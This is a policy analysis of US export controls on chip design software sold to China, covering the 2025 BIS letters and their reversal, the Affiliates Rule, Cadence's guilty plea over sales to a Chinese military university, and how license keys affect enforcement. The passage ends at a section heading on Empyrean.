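Members of Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the bill has passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee. It is mainly meant to write the existing controls on chipmaking equipment into law and to make allies such as Japan and the Netherlands match them, including the limits on servicing machines already in China.

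The bill would not create a countrywide control on design software. *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (Baumgartner, 2026) mentions the software needed to design advanced chips only in an opening statement of Congress's views, which has no legal force. The binding definition of restricted equipment includes software only if it is part of chipmaking machines or helps to produce them.

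Another part of the bill could still cover design software. It would deny certain Chinese facilities, including Chinese-owned factories that make advanced chips, such as SMIC's, any item that is or can be made subject to US export rules. Foundries use design software to develop cell libraries and test their design kits, for example, so the bill would block those sales. SMIC is already on the Entity List, so the main change would be that a future administration could not relax the restriction on its own. A Chinese design company with no factory would fall outside this provision and could keep buying whatever BIS's rules allow.

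## The 2025 order halting design software sales to China, and its reversal

On May 23, 2025, BIS wrote to Cadence that it now needed an export license to supply ordinary design software to anyone in China. It sent Synopsys a similar letter six days later and notified Siemens too. No published rule had restricted design software so broadly. BIS withdrew the restrictions on July 2, three weeks after American and Chinese negotiators met in London and agreed to ease export curbs on both sides. China agreed to ease its curbs on critical minerals, especially rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for cars, electronics and weapons. China refines most of the world's rare earths.

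### From the first letter to the withdrawal

China began controlling exports of certain rare earths in April 2025, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), while it and the United States were raising tariffs on each other. A truce announced in Geneva on May 12 cut the tariffs, but American officials soon complained that China was still holding back rare earths. BIS's letter to Cadence came 11 days after the truce.

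BIS did not publish the letters, so the companies' statements are the main record of them. Synopsys (2025) announced its letter the day it arrived. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025) quotes Cadence's filing and a Siemens spokesperson on how the restrictions ended.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | The United States and China announce a tariff truce in Geneva |
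| May 23 | BIS's letter to Cadence |
| May 29 | Synopsys receives its letter and suspends its financial guidance |
| June 5 | Presidents Trump and Xi speak by phone |
| June 9–10 | Negotiators meet in London |
| July 2 | BIS withdraws the restrictions, effective immediately |
| July 3 | Siemens says it has restored access and resumed sales |

The restriction lasted 40 days for Cadence, from May 23 to July 2, and 34 days for Synopsys.

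For six days, a letter restricted Cadence but not its closest competitor. The delay hardly mattered, because no customer could move a chip project from one vendor's tools to the other's in a week. Smaller vendors were a bigger potential loophole, because an American specialist that had not received a letter could have kept selling to China. BIS could have prevented this by sending more letters or publishing a rule.

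Some customers may have regained access early. DIGITIMES (2025) reported in a June 9 headline that design software had been "quietly restored" to some Chinese companies after the phone call between the presidents. If so, the restoration was partial, because Synopsys (2025) was still "working to restore access" on July 2.

The withdrawal did not change the older rules. BIS sent a similar letter, and later a similar withdrawal, to Enterprise Products Partners, an American pipeline company, which published the withdrawal. In it, BIS reminded the company that all other restrictions in the regulations still applied, including those based on the product, the buyer and the use. Huawei therefore remained cut off after July 2, and vendors still needed an export license for software specially designed for gate-all-around chips.

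### A letter aimed at a whole country

An "is informed" letter usually names a particular customer, such as a laboratory that BIS suspects of weapons work, and the vendor can still sell to everyone else. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) cites Cadence's public filing, which says the company's letter required an export license for software under ECCN 3D991 and technology under 3E991. The requirement applied whenever a party to the transaction was in China, or was a Chinese military end user anywhere. BIS said there was an unacceptable risk that the items would be put to military use.

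The letter also covered transfers within China, so buying through an intermediary offered no legal way around it.

Kirkland & Ellis call this a novel use of a BIS letter because the agency treated China itself as the diversion risk. That slightly overstates the novelty, since the law firm also notes that a letter in April 2025 had stopped Nvidia from exporting its H20 AI chip to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. But the H20 was a single product built for AI computing, while 3D991 covers most design software. The Shanghai company that designs chips for washing machines could buy from Cadence without an export license on May 22 but needed one by May 24.

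BIS could still have approved sales to harmless customers, and the order might have become a slow system of case-by-case permission if it had lasted longer. But agencies have up to 90 days to decide on an application, more than twice as long as the order lasted, so for most customers the order worked as a complete halt.

### What stopped and what kept running

Kirkland & Ellis write that the letters did not affect software already installed on customers' own computers, but did prohibit updates, patches and other services. New sales also stopped, as did much of what customers got through the vendors' websites, since a download counts as an export. An engineer in Shanghai could still run place and route on a half-finished chip, but could not get help from the vendor if the tool crashed.

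A month without vendor updates or support is a nuisance for a project in the middle of its schedule, where engineers can postpone an upgrade and work around known bugs. It is worse for a team that is close to tape-out and finds a problem only the vendor can fix, or for one that is about to start on a new process and needs the matching version of the tool.

The serious danger was expiry, because the letters covered license keys as well as the software they unlock. If software licenses run for one to three years, as Richardson and Aarne report, and end evenly through the year, the share that expired during Synopsys's 34 days was between

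34 ÷ 1,095 = 3 percent (three-year terms) and 34 ÷ 365 = 9 percent (one-year terms).

Over the 40 days that the order applied to Cadence, an estimated 4 to 11 percent of Chinese customers lost a tool they were using, so most probably did not. If the order had lasted a full year, the same calculation puts the share between a third and all of them. The pressure on China in June 2025 came mostly from what would happen if the order stayed in place, and negotiators on both sides could work that out.

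The order may still have changed what Chinese companies did in those weeks. A chip takes a year or more to design, so a manager who doesn't know whether the tools will work next spring has a good reason to delay starting one. Synopsys's executives later blamed the restrictions for disrupting new designs in China, according to Particle.news' *Synopsys Slashes Profit Outlook After IP Deal Shortfall as Shares Tumble*. They had an interest in citing a cause outside their control, but the explanation fits how customers buy.

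### The money at stake

China provided about 16 percent of Synopsys's revenue and 12 percent of Cadence's in their last full financial years before the order. That was about $980 million of Synopsys's roughly $6.13 billion and $560 million of Cadence's roughly $4.64 billion. Siemens's exposure is unknown.

If sales in China had simply stopped for the length of each order and never been made up, the loss would have been about

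$980 million × 34/365 = $91 million for Synopsys, and $560 million × 40/365 = $61 million for Cadence.

These figures are crude. Customers can postpone a purchase until July, which lowers the loss, but a canceled chip project also eliminates years of later purchases. Investors were pricing in restrictions lasting much longer than 40 days. Shares in both companies fell by about a tenth on May 28, when the Financial Times reported the restrictions. The next day Synopsys suspended its guidance for the quarter and the full year because it could not yet estimate the damage.

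Investors in China expected local design software makers to benefit. Shares in Primarius and Semitronix each rose 20 percent on May 29, the most their exchanges allow in a day (Liao 2025, *Chinese Chip Design Software Stocks Jump as Synopsys, Cadence Weigh Impact*). On May 30, Primarius rose another 4.3 percent and Semitronix fell 3.2 percent.

### Security measure or bargaining counter?

BIS's official reason was military diversion, which is a real risk. Missile chips are designed with the same simulators and layout tools as phone chips. The existing rule on military end users depends on what the vendor knows or ought to know about its customer, and a military laboratory can buy through a company with a harmless name. A requirement covering the whole country applies even if the vendor doesn't detect this. Keeping the letters secret also had a security rationale, since a proposed rule with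 a comment period would have given Chinese designers weeks to stock up on software.

But the reversal is hard to explain on this account. If design software posed an unacceptable risk of diversion on May 23, it presumably still did on July 2. BIS announced no new safeguard and no finding that the risk had fallen. It also dropped the requirement entirely instead of narrowing it, for example by exempting chips for household appliances.

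The pipeline company's letter supports the same conclusion. Enterprise Products needed an export license if a party to the sale was in China or was a Chinese military end user, the same two conditions Cadence faced. The product was mainly ethane, a gas that Chinese factories turn into plastics. Restricting ethane makes little sense as a military control, but it could put pressure on China because Chinese plants had come to depend on American supply. BIS withdrew both sets of letters on the same day.

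By late June, American officials were fairly open about the connection. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes BIS, said that the United States would remove its countermeasures once China delivered rare earths. While the letters were still in force, Kirkland & Ellis had described them as consistent with a wider effort to gain leverage in the rare-earth negotiations. It also suggested that the administration might retract them if relations improved, which the administration did within weeks.

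It is still unclear why BIS sent the letters. Officials who had long wanted a broad control on design software may have used the trade dispute to impose one, and others may have given it up once China made an offer. Senator Cotton and Representative McCaul had raised the idea of a countrywide requirement years before the negotiations over magnets. The evidence that BIS withdrew the order as part of a bargain is very strong, but there is less evidence that it imposed the order only to have something to trade. Still, the letters' breadth and timing, and the restrictions on ethane exports, make that the more likely explanation.

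### What each side gained

The United States got a promise that China would export more rare earths, which mattered far more to carmakers and arms manufacturers than a month of design software sales. But China was only promising to restore a supply that had flowed freely until April, and it kept the licensing system it had used to cut that supply off.

China regained access to the design software on the terms in force on May 22, before the order. The software part of the deal formally gave it nothing else, but Beijing had learned that its control over rare earths could get an American export control reversed within weeks. China was also reviewing Synopsys's purchase of Ansys at the time, and approved it 12 days after BIS withdrew the letters.

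Nobody outside the talks can say how much design software contributed to the American side of the bargain, because Washington had also restricted ethane and some aircraft equipment. Export Compliance Daily reported in July that the fate of the aircraft restrictions was unclear. China might have conceded as much for jet engine parts alone. The software letters had the advantage of being easy to impose and quick to undo, since three companies could shut off a country's access in days and start restoring it as soon as BIS withdrew the letters.

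The episode hurt the vendors because Chinese customers who had considered American tools a safe choice now knew they could lose access without warning, for reasons unrelated to their own behavior. Even designers of harmless chips had a reason to keep a local tool in reserve.

### The October threat and the Affiliates Rule

The summer's deal lasted until September 29, 2025, when BIS issued what exporters call the Affiliates Rule. The rule extended export restrictions to any company owned 50 percent or more by one or more companies on the Entity List or BIS's list of military end users (Thompson Hine, *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule*, 2025). The Treasury Department had long applied a similar test in its financial sanctions.

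The Affiliates Rule matters for design software because the Entity List otherwise covers only the organizations it names. BIS had to list 68 of Huawei's affiliates individually in 2019, and a listed company can set up a new subsidiary faster than BIS can add it. The rule also adds together the stakes of different listed companies. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a chip designer in Shenzhen and another owns 25 percent, their combined stake is 55 percent, so Synopsys would need an export license to sell the designer even an ordinary simulator. Synopsys would first have to find out who owned the designer, which can be difficult when the shares are held through several holding companies.

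China responded on October 9 by greatly widening its rare-earth controls and adding controls on industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to AsiaOne. The next day Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and export controls on "any and all critical software", both starting November 1.

The administration did not publish a definition of critical software. Design tools were an obvious candidate after the May order, but the phrase could equally have covered operating systems, databases or the programs that run factories. A control that broad would have been far harder to carry out than the May order, which made the threat less believable. BIS had been able to halt most design software sales with a few letters because the industry is so concentrated. Thousands of companies sell software to China, and a published rule would have needed a list of products,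 which takes time to write and gives customers time to prepare.

Trump and Xi met in South Korea on October 30, and the controls on critical software did not take effect on November 1. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025) notes that China suspended its October 9 restrictions at those talks. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for all countries, not only China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, rather than BIS, announced the suspension in a television interview, according to ArentFox Schiff (2025).

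BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule rather than repealing it. Its license requirements were to take effect again after November 9, 2026, unless BIS extended the suspension, according to Paul, Weiss' *White House Announces One Year Suspension of Export Controls Affiliates Rule* (2025). ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that Bessent announced an extension of the wider truce on September 23, 2026, on the eve of talks between Trump and Xi in Washington. He said the two sides were exploring a bigger deal but did not promise one by the new January 10 deadline.

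The formal steps followed in November. On November 9, the Bureau of Industry and Security published *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which keeps the Affiliates Rule on hold through January 10, 2027. AsiaOne reports that China extended its pause on the October 2025 rare-earth controls to January 10, 2027, on the same day. China has also suspended limits on exporting certain other critical minerals to the United States until January 27, 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

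BIS wrote the Affiliates Rule to close a gap that let listed companies obtain American technology. Whether that gap is open now depends on trade talks, on a timetable that matches China's to the day. This is stronger evidence of bargaining than anything in the May episode, because both governments put the dates in writing. Until the suspension ends, a vendor can sell ordinary tools to an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company if no other rule prevents the sale. A vendor negotiating a three-year contract with such a customer in December 2026 can't know whether it will be allowed to keep supplying the customer after the first month.

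### The vendors' business in China since the order

Synopsys and Cadence kept growing in China under the older controls. Each increased its annual sales there by nearly 50 percent between 2021 and its last full year before the order. That period began two years after Huawei's listing and included the introduction of controls on gate-all-around software. The two companies may have lost some sales because of the older controls, but growth elsewhere in China exceeded any losses.

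The 2025 order was in effect for 34 of the 92 days in Synopsys's third fiscal quarter, which ran from May 1 to July 31. Synopsys (2025) reported revenue of $1.740 billion, up 14 percent, including two weeks of sales from Ansys. But revenue from licensed design blocks fell 8 percent to $427.6 million, according to Particle.news. Executives blamed both the disruption in China and a pullback by a major foundry customer. Synopsys shares fell by more than a third in a day.

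It makes sense that design blocks suffered more than tools. A customer buys an interface or a memory controller when it starts a chip, so a delayed project means a lost sale in that quarter. Vendors record much of their tool revenue evenly over multi-year contracts. Cadence depends less on design blocks, which would have given it some protection.

China explains only part of the cut to Synopsys's profit forecast. The company lowered its expected adjusted earnings for the year by 16 percent, from about $15.15 a share to $12.78. The Ansys purchase, which closed during the same quarter, brought new shares and a large debt. Interest alone cost Synopsys $146.5 million in those three months. The foundry customer accounts for part of the rest, and Synopsys did not publish a separate figure for the order.

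A year later, Synopsys's business as a whole had recovered. Synopsys (2026) reported revenue of $2.477 billion for the quarter that ended in July 2026. In the earnings call, transcribed in StatementDog's *新思科技 (SNPS) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2026), the company reported growth of 8.5 percent for design tools and about 11 percent for design blocks, which brought in $474 million. The growth in design blocks is measured from a low base, because their revenue had fallen 8 percent to $427.6 million in the quarter of the order. That fall implies revenue of about $465 million in the same quarter of 2024, so design-block revenue grew only about 2 percent in two years.

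That recovery does not show that sales in China recovered. Management credited demand for AI chips and data center equipment, and many of the customers it named are American. The main results divide revenue by product type, not by country. Synopsys said its targets for the rest of the year assumed no further changes to export controls or the Entity List, so it still treats another order as a possibility it cannot quantify.

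Along with the order and the older controls, local competition affected the vendors' sales, and it was already growing before May 2025. An analysis in The Republic of Agora (2025) estimated the big three's share of China's design software market at nearly 70 percent, down over the past few years as Chinese companies grew. Other estimates were 90 percent for around 2020 and 80 percent in 2025. These estimates probably count different products, so the size of the decline is uncertain, but the big three are far ahead in all of them. In late 2025, DIGITIMES's *Synopsys confronts a split China market as it pivots to next-gen IP* described Synopsys as under increased pressure in China from geopolitics and competitors.

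These influences can be separated mostly by their timing. Sales that customers only postponed in June 2025 should have returned within a quarter or two. Customers lost to Chinese toolmakers would not return, and those losses would appear gradually as multi-year contracts ended. Many of the contracts in force in May 2025 end in 2027 or 2028. The weak quarter for design blocks fits the pattern of postponed sales. It is too early to see much of the lasting loss, and when it does appear, the order's effect will be hard to separate from that of steadily improving Chinese tools, because each makes the other more effective.

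### Synopsys and Chinese AI models

On September 30, 2026, Synopsys announced a multi-year agreement with OpenAI to develop GPT-Synopsys, an AI model for chip design (Synopsys, 2026). Engineers will be able to give the model a goal, such as fixing the slow paths in a layout, and it will run Synopsys's tools, read the results and try again.

Nikkei Asia then reported that Synopsys wanted to do something similar with Chinese AI developers. Two Chinese accounts relay the interview behind that report, IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026) and 快科技's *芯片设计变天！EDA龙头新思科技探索与中国AI实验室合作* (2026). Both attribute the plan to Ravi Subramanian, the company's chief product management officer. He said Synopsys was exploring partnerships with Chinese AI labs to build comparable tools for the Chinese market, which is more tentative than some of the wording around his remarks. Neither account mentions a specific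 partner, a signed agreement or a date. Subramanian also said that the company must follow American government rules.

Those rules would not necessarily prevent such a partnership. Most of Synopsys's tools still fall under 3D991, and having a Chinese model operate an installed copy does not change the copy's classification. But if the partner were Zhipu, one of China's best-known AI developers, Synopsys would need an export license to share even routine technical documents, because Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025. The end-use rule would also apply if Synopsys knew a customer was using the combined system to design an advanced processor for SMIC to make.

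Such a partnership would need more continuous contact than an ordinary sale. The AI lab would have to learn how each new version of the tools behaves, and Synopsys's engineers would have to help when the model used them incorrectly. Another letter like the one of May 29, 2025, would stop this contact the day it arrived, even if every installed copy of the software kept working.

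## Cadence's sales to a Chinese military university: can controls on licensed software be enforced?

On July 28, 2025, 26 days after BIS withdrew its letters on design software, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to break American export law. Its Chinese subsidiary had supplied a military university on the Entity List for five years. The letters had worked within days because the vendors obeyed them. In the Cadence case, some of the vendor's own staff wanted the illegal sales and helped hide the customer's identity.

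### A customer with no public record

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), in Changsha, answers to the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. BIS put it on the Entity List on February 18, 2015, for using American processors in its TianHe supercomputers, which American officials believed helped simulate nuclear explosions. From then on, Cadence needed an export license to sell it even ordinary design tools.

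Cadence had a long-standing customer in the same city called Central South CAD Center (CSCC), to which it had sold since 2002. Cadence's database gave CSCC's address as 54 Beiya Road. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, that address does not exist, but 54 Deya Road is on the university's campus. CSCC was an alias for the university. Between September 2015 and September 2020, Cadence's Shanghai subsidiary made 56 exports to it without an export license, worth $45.3 million in all:

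| What Cadence supplied | Transactions | Value | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, sold | 10 | $22.0 million | 48% |
| Hardware, lent (with a little software) | 22 | $9.9 million | 22% |
| Licensed design blocks | 7 | $10.8 million | 24% |
| Software | 17 | $2.6 million | 6% |

(The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* gives the number as at least 59, but the plea agreement and the BIS order both say 56.)

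Software made up only a small part of the sales by value. About 70 percent was hardware, including emulators, which Cadence's staff had to install and service on the campus, so the invisibility of software does not explain why the sales went unnoticed. The sales were also growing, and the itemized list in the BIS order includes about $18.5 million of exports in the first nine months of 2020, more than 40 percent of the five-year total. A 2019 review of the account by Cadence's sales team promised strong support for a "7nm project", so the university was getting help with a fairly advanced chip.

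### What Cadence's employees knew

Cadence's export control officer emailed colleagues about the university's listing on the day it happened, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025). In May 2015 the head of sales in China told staff to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". In January 2016 the salesperson on the account offered a professor at the university a choice of names for future projects, and the professor kept CSCC. In October 2019 a sales manager told a colleague to recall a weekly email and resend it without its reference to the People's Liberation Army.

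The technicians who serviced the hardware also knew where they were. One called the site a "military based campus", and another said that it had no email or internet access.

Cadence admitted that some employees in China hid the customer's identity from its compliance staff. That explains only part of the failure, because managers elsewhere in the company had strong clues. In August 2016 the vice president for the Asia Pacific region told a senior colleague that CSCC designed chips for TianHe, the supercomputers that had put the university on the Entity List. In April 2020, after nine years of credit reviews, a credit manager reported finding almost nothing about CSCC in any public source. Cadence then exported another $15.6 million of products to CSCC.

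Commissions may explain the salesperson's behavior. In 2020, commissions potentially linked to CSCC made up almost half of the salesperson's pay. For three managers above the salesperson, the share was between 0.5 and 1.4 percent, so they probably cared more about overall sales. In 2016, the regional vice president complained that Cadence was losing CSCC's business to competitors after it held back hardware over a late payment.

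Until 2019, Cadence had one export control officer. That officer trained the sales staff to report warning signs, such as a customer's link to the Chinese military, but relied on them to do so.

### The transfer to Phytium

In mid-2020, after BIS changed its rule on military end users, Cadence's compliance staff reviewed its customers in China. They could find no public record that CSCC existed, but Cadence's own files listed contacts with university email addresses and showed that its hardware was on the campus. Cadence stopped selling to CSCC on September 10, 2020. A search of the same customer database in 2015 would probably have revealed CSCC's connection to the university.

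The head of CSCC complained to a senior Cadence executive in October. The executive passed the complaint on to colleagues and remarked that Cadence "did not learn the painful lesson", because its competitors were still doing business with CSCC. Cadence then agreed to let CSCC transfer its contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that supplied processors for TianHe.

Cadence had some grounds for treating Phytium differently. Phytium was a legally separate company and was not yet on the Entity List. It gave Cadence verifiable addresses and promised in writing that its products had no military use and that no listed organization would use the tools. But the head of CSCC had written that CSCC was effectively Phytium, and a Cadence employee described the two as "the same customer". When Cadence's auditors needed a contact at each, the salesperson named the same university professor for both.

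Cadence transferred software and design blocks to Phytium between November 2020 and February 2021. The transfers were illegal even though BIS had not yet listed Phytium, because American export rules forbid a company to deal in an item that it knows has already been involved in a violation. By then Cadence knew that CSCC's copies had gone to the university. It stopped dealing with Phytium on March 31, 2021, before transferring any hardware, and BIS listed Phytium eight days later.

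### How long enforcement took

Cadence did not volunteer what it had found. BIS subpoenaed the company in February 2021, and the settlement documents do not include the reason for the subpoena.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2015 | BIS puts the university on the Entity List |
| September 2020 | Cadence stops selling to CSCC |
| February 2021 | BIS subpoenas Cadence |
| November 2021 | BIS sends Cadence an "is informed" letter about CSCC |
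| June 2022 | BIS adds CSCC to the Entity List as an alias of the university |
| November 2023 | Cadence receives a grand jury subpoena |
| July 2025 | Cadence agrees to plead guilty and settles with BIS |

The settlement came almost four and a half years after the first subpoena. BIS did not add the university's alias, CSCC, to the Entity List until June 28, 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information*, the formal charge against Cadence. That was more than seven years after BIS listed the university and 21 months after Cadence stopped selling. Until then, a vendor that checked its customers against the list would not have found CSCC.

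American officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a buyer's premises in China, and they are unlikely to get it for a military campus. The case against Cadence rested largely on the company's own records, which it collected outside China. Cadence lost part of its credit for cooperating because it did not proactively obtain certain employee communications or arrange interviews with certain staff in China.

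### How $213 million became $140.6 million

BIS imposed a civil penalty of $95.3 million. The criminal penalty was $117.8 million, which consisted of a fine and the forfeiture of the full value of the exports. The law allowed a fine of up to twice that value, or $90.6 million, and prosecutors took off 20 percent for Cadence's cooperation and its improved compliance program. Each agency then counted some of the money Cadence paid to the other:

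| Penalty | Announced | Credited | Left to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $72.5 million | $24.8 million | $47.7 million |
| Forfeiture | $45.3 million | None | $45.3 million |
| BIS civil penalty | $95.3 million | $47.7 million | $47.7 million |
| Total (rounded) | $213.1 million | $72.5 million | $140.6 million |

The net total is about 3.1 times the value of the exports. Imagine a vendor that cares only about money and expects the same treatment. If all its revenue from an illegal sale were profit, the sale would pay on average whenever the chance of detection was below

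1 ÷ 3.1 = 32 percent.

If only half the revenue were profit, the threshold would be 16 percent. The calculation leaves out legal fees, the damage from a conviction and the possibility that BIS would take away the company's right to export, which could ruin a vendor with customers worldwide. The deterrent is probably strong for a company as a whole, but a salesperson who earns half of a year's pay from one account has different incentives, because the company pays the fine. Cadence dismissed the salesperson on this account only in September 2024. The plea agreement does not protect individuals from prosecution.

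BIS also ordered Cadence to carry out two internal audits of its export compliance. The first covers the year from September 2025 and the second covers the following year, with reports due by March 1, 2027 and March 1, 2028. Cadence must give BIS the records of any possible violations it finds. The plea agreement adds three years of probation from the date of sentencing, with yearly reports to prosecutors. The Justice Department decided against an independent monitor because Cadence had already hired more compliance staff and started screening its customers and databases more thoroughly.

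### What a vendor can control after delivery

A customer usually installs design software on its own computers, along with a license server, a small program that holds the license key and authorizes each use of a tool when an engineer starts it. The key specifies which products the customer has paid for, how many people may use them at once and when the license expires. Vendors commonly tie the key to an identifier of the server machine, so that copying the key to another machine doesn't create a second license.

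The license server can record who ran which tool, when and on which computer, but it belongs to the customer. The vendor sees those records only if the customer sends them or the contract allows an audit. Some contracts require regular usage reports, especially when the customer has bought a shared pool of capacity. A site without internet access, like the one on the university's campus, can't send reports to the vendor automatically.

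| Method | What the vendor can learn | What the vendor can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Key tied to a machine | The identifier of the server | Use through a different server |
| Fixed-term key | When the customer needs a renewal | All use after the end date |
| Usage reports | How much each tool runs, and sometimes where | Nothing directly |
| Download portal | Email and network addresses, and the versions taken | New versions and patches |
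| Technical support | The customer's problems, and often its manufacturing process | Advice and repairs |
| Cloud access | Who logs in and what they run | All use, immediately |

When a license key expires, the installed program normally won't start. The customer keeps its design files, and other tools can read the ones in standard formats, but a half-finished layout in a vendor's own format may be hard to move. If the vendor ends support while the key is still valid, the tool keeps running, as installed copies did during the 2025 order.

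Cloud access gives the vendor the most control because the software never leaves the vendor's machines. But many chip companies dislike keeping their designs on somebody else's computers.

Alongside the 56 exports, the Bureau of Industry and Security charged Cadence over downloads by three listed companies that Cadence had already dropped as customers. Gaps in its download system left Mikron, a Russian chipmaker, able to download software until August 2018, Huawei until April 2021 and SMIC until December 2021. The mistake did limited damage because the companies lacked keys to most of the software they downloaded.

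License keys did not keep the university from using the software, because Cadence employees emailed keys for CSCC's contract to university staff at their university addresses. Some of CSCC's users had also registered on the download portal with Phytium email addresses, but Cadence did not act on this evidence for years. A key can block a customer that the vendor has decided to refuse, but it doesn't help if the vendor has recorded the customer under the wrong name.

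### License keys as exports

The BIS rule of December 2024 gives a key the same classification as the software it unlocks. BIS's explanation in the Federal Register (2024) includes keys that renew an existing license, so a renewal key for a 3D991 place-and-route tool is also a 3D991 item. Under the same explanation, keys for hardware take the classification of the corresponding software. BIS called its treatment of keys a clarification. Its earlier text had dealt only with "access information", a separate category in the regulations.

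*U.S. Export Controls on Software License Keys*, by the American law firm Barnes & Thornburg, notes that a vendor may have needed no export license for a customer's first key but need one for the renewal if BIS has since put the customer on the Entity List.

Suppose a chip designer in Shanghai buys a three-year software license and receives a new key every 12 months. If BIS lists the company in month 14, the vendor cannot send the third key without an export license, and the tool stops after month 24. The company gets ten more months of use after the listing, compared with 22 if the vendor had issued a single key for all three years. If listings fall at random during a key's term, the average delay is half the term, or 6 months for a one-year key and 18 months for a three-year key.

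How long a license key lasts therefore matters almost as much as the wording of the rule. Shorter-lived keys would make any new control take effect sooner, but Chinese customers would trust American tools less, and a customer can ask for longer-lived keys for that reason. The ten-year licenses that Huawei reportedly bought in 2019 would be an extreme case.

### The weak points

The university's alias was a crude disguise, with a false address, no public records and contacts who used the university's email. A front company with a real office, a website and some ordinary business would be much harder to spot. Written assurances from buyers do not solve this problem, because a buyer that lies about its identity can also lie about its plans. Phytium signed such an assurance, and about five months later BIS listed it for supporting the Chinese military.

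A countrywide rule avoids the problem of false names. The 2025 letters would have covered CSCC under any name, because Cadence knew the customer was in Changsha.

Offices in other countries weaken even a countrywide rule. A Chinese company may own a chip-design subsidiary in Singapore that has good reason to buy the tools. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, a parent's listing alone does not prevent the sale unless the vendor knows that the tools are going to the parent. Expertise can also cross borders. In August 2016, a year and a half after the university was listed, Cadence's Chinese subsidiary prepared letters that named the university and invited CSCC staff to a training event in Israel.

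Remote use makes enforcement harder because engineers often work on a server in another city or country, and the license key identifies only the server, not the person using it. A vendor might notice that a small office runs far more jobs than its staff could need, but only if it receives and reads usage reports.

Unlicensed copying happens even among American companies. In 2017 Synopsys sued Ubiquiti, an American maker of networking equipment, alleging that its employees had used counterfeit keys. A court can order a company with American offices and customers to stop, but a Chinese military laboratory has little to fear from such a lawsuit. Outsiders cannot say how common unlicensed design tools are in China. Unlicensed users get no support from the vendor, so they cannot send in a failing design and ask for a repair.

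The vendor's interest in the sale may be the most serious weakness, since it affects all the others. BIS depends on vendors to examine their customers, and a vendor that does so carefully will lose business to one that doesn't. Cadence executives raised this concern in 2016 and again in 2020. After Cadence cut off the university, a vice president asked whether a dispute over hardware on loan might affect revenue from a new deal with Phytium. Large penalties help to correct this incentive, as long as competitors believe they could be penalized too.

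### Software compared with a machine

Chip design software is much easier to divert than a machine that prints chips. The machine weighs many tons and has a serial number, and the manufacturer's engineers usually have to install and maintain it on site, so they know where it is. Software has none of these features, and making a thousand copies costs no more than making one.

The Cadence case suggests that the physical advantage is smaller than it seems. Technicians knew that the emulators were on a military campus, but the people who made export decisions either didn't know or didn't ask. Getting hardware back was also difficult. In November 2020, two months after Cadence stopped selling to CSCC, a sales manager warned colleagues that the customer was using all the machines on loan and would not accept a delay to its projects.

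Software is easier to restrict after a sale than manufacturing equipment is. A factory can keep a machine running for many years if it can get or make spare parts, but a program with a fixed-term license key stops working on a known date. Design tools also lose value faster, because a layout tool without current process data is of little use for a new manufacturing process, while a lithography machine can still print the same patterns ten years later.

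### Which controls can be enforced

Controls are easiest to enforce on new versions, renewals and technical support, because the vendor has to act again each time it provides them. If BIS lists a customer under its real name, a vendor with a competent compliance department can cut off all three within days. Support is probably the hardest to keep getting through a front company, because the vendor's engineers can't give useful advice without learning what the customer is building. The university did get support for years, but from employees who knew or could have known who it was.

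Controls on old versions are close to unenforceable. A vendor normally cannot revoke a key it has issued to a server with no outside connection, and a perpetual license never expires. Unlicensed copies of an old version also remain useful to anyone who does not plan to change manufacturing processes. The law still covers these copies, but nobody can enforce it inside a Chinese laboratory.

A control on design software therefore works best against a company that wants to follow each new generation of manufacturing, and it takes effect over one to three years as license keys expire and processes change. It works poorly against users content with an older process. Many military chips can use older processes, because weapons stay in service for decades and often need reliability more than speed. BIS cited military use as its reason for the 2025 letters, but tools already in China would be enough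 for much of that use.

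## Empyrean and China's other design software companies

China has built its own chip design software under an embargo once before. In the 1980s, Chinese engineers could not freely buy Western design tools because the United States and its allies coordinated limits on exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. A Chinese state project produced a substitute, the Panda system, around 1990. Members of the Panda team later helped start Empyrean, now China's largest maker of chip design software.

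After CoCom closed in 1994, Chinese companies had little reason to choose Panda over Cadence or Synopsys. The foreign vendors spread their research costs over customers worldwide, while Panda had only China's few chip designers. Foreign foundries prepared their process files for Western tools, and Chinese engineers trained on those tools. Each chip designed with foreign software also brought the software's vendor more income and bug reports, so the gap tended to widen.

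A few companies survived or started in these years. Kleinhans dates Empyrean to 2009 and says it merged with ICScape, an American company, in 2012. Primarius and Xpeedic both began in 2010. The main revival came after the United States acted against ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019, which showed Chinese companies that their foreign suppliers could be ordered to stop selling to them. By 2022, estimates of the number of Chinese toolmakers ranged from about 30 to more than 50, and many of the startups were less than four years old. Empyrean, Primarius and another toolmaker, Semitronix, went public between December 2021 and August 2022. That August, investors valued Empyrean at $8.4 billion, 100 times its 2021 revenue.

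### What Empyrean can and cannot do

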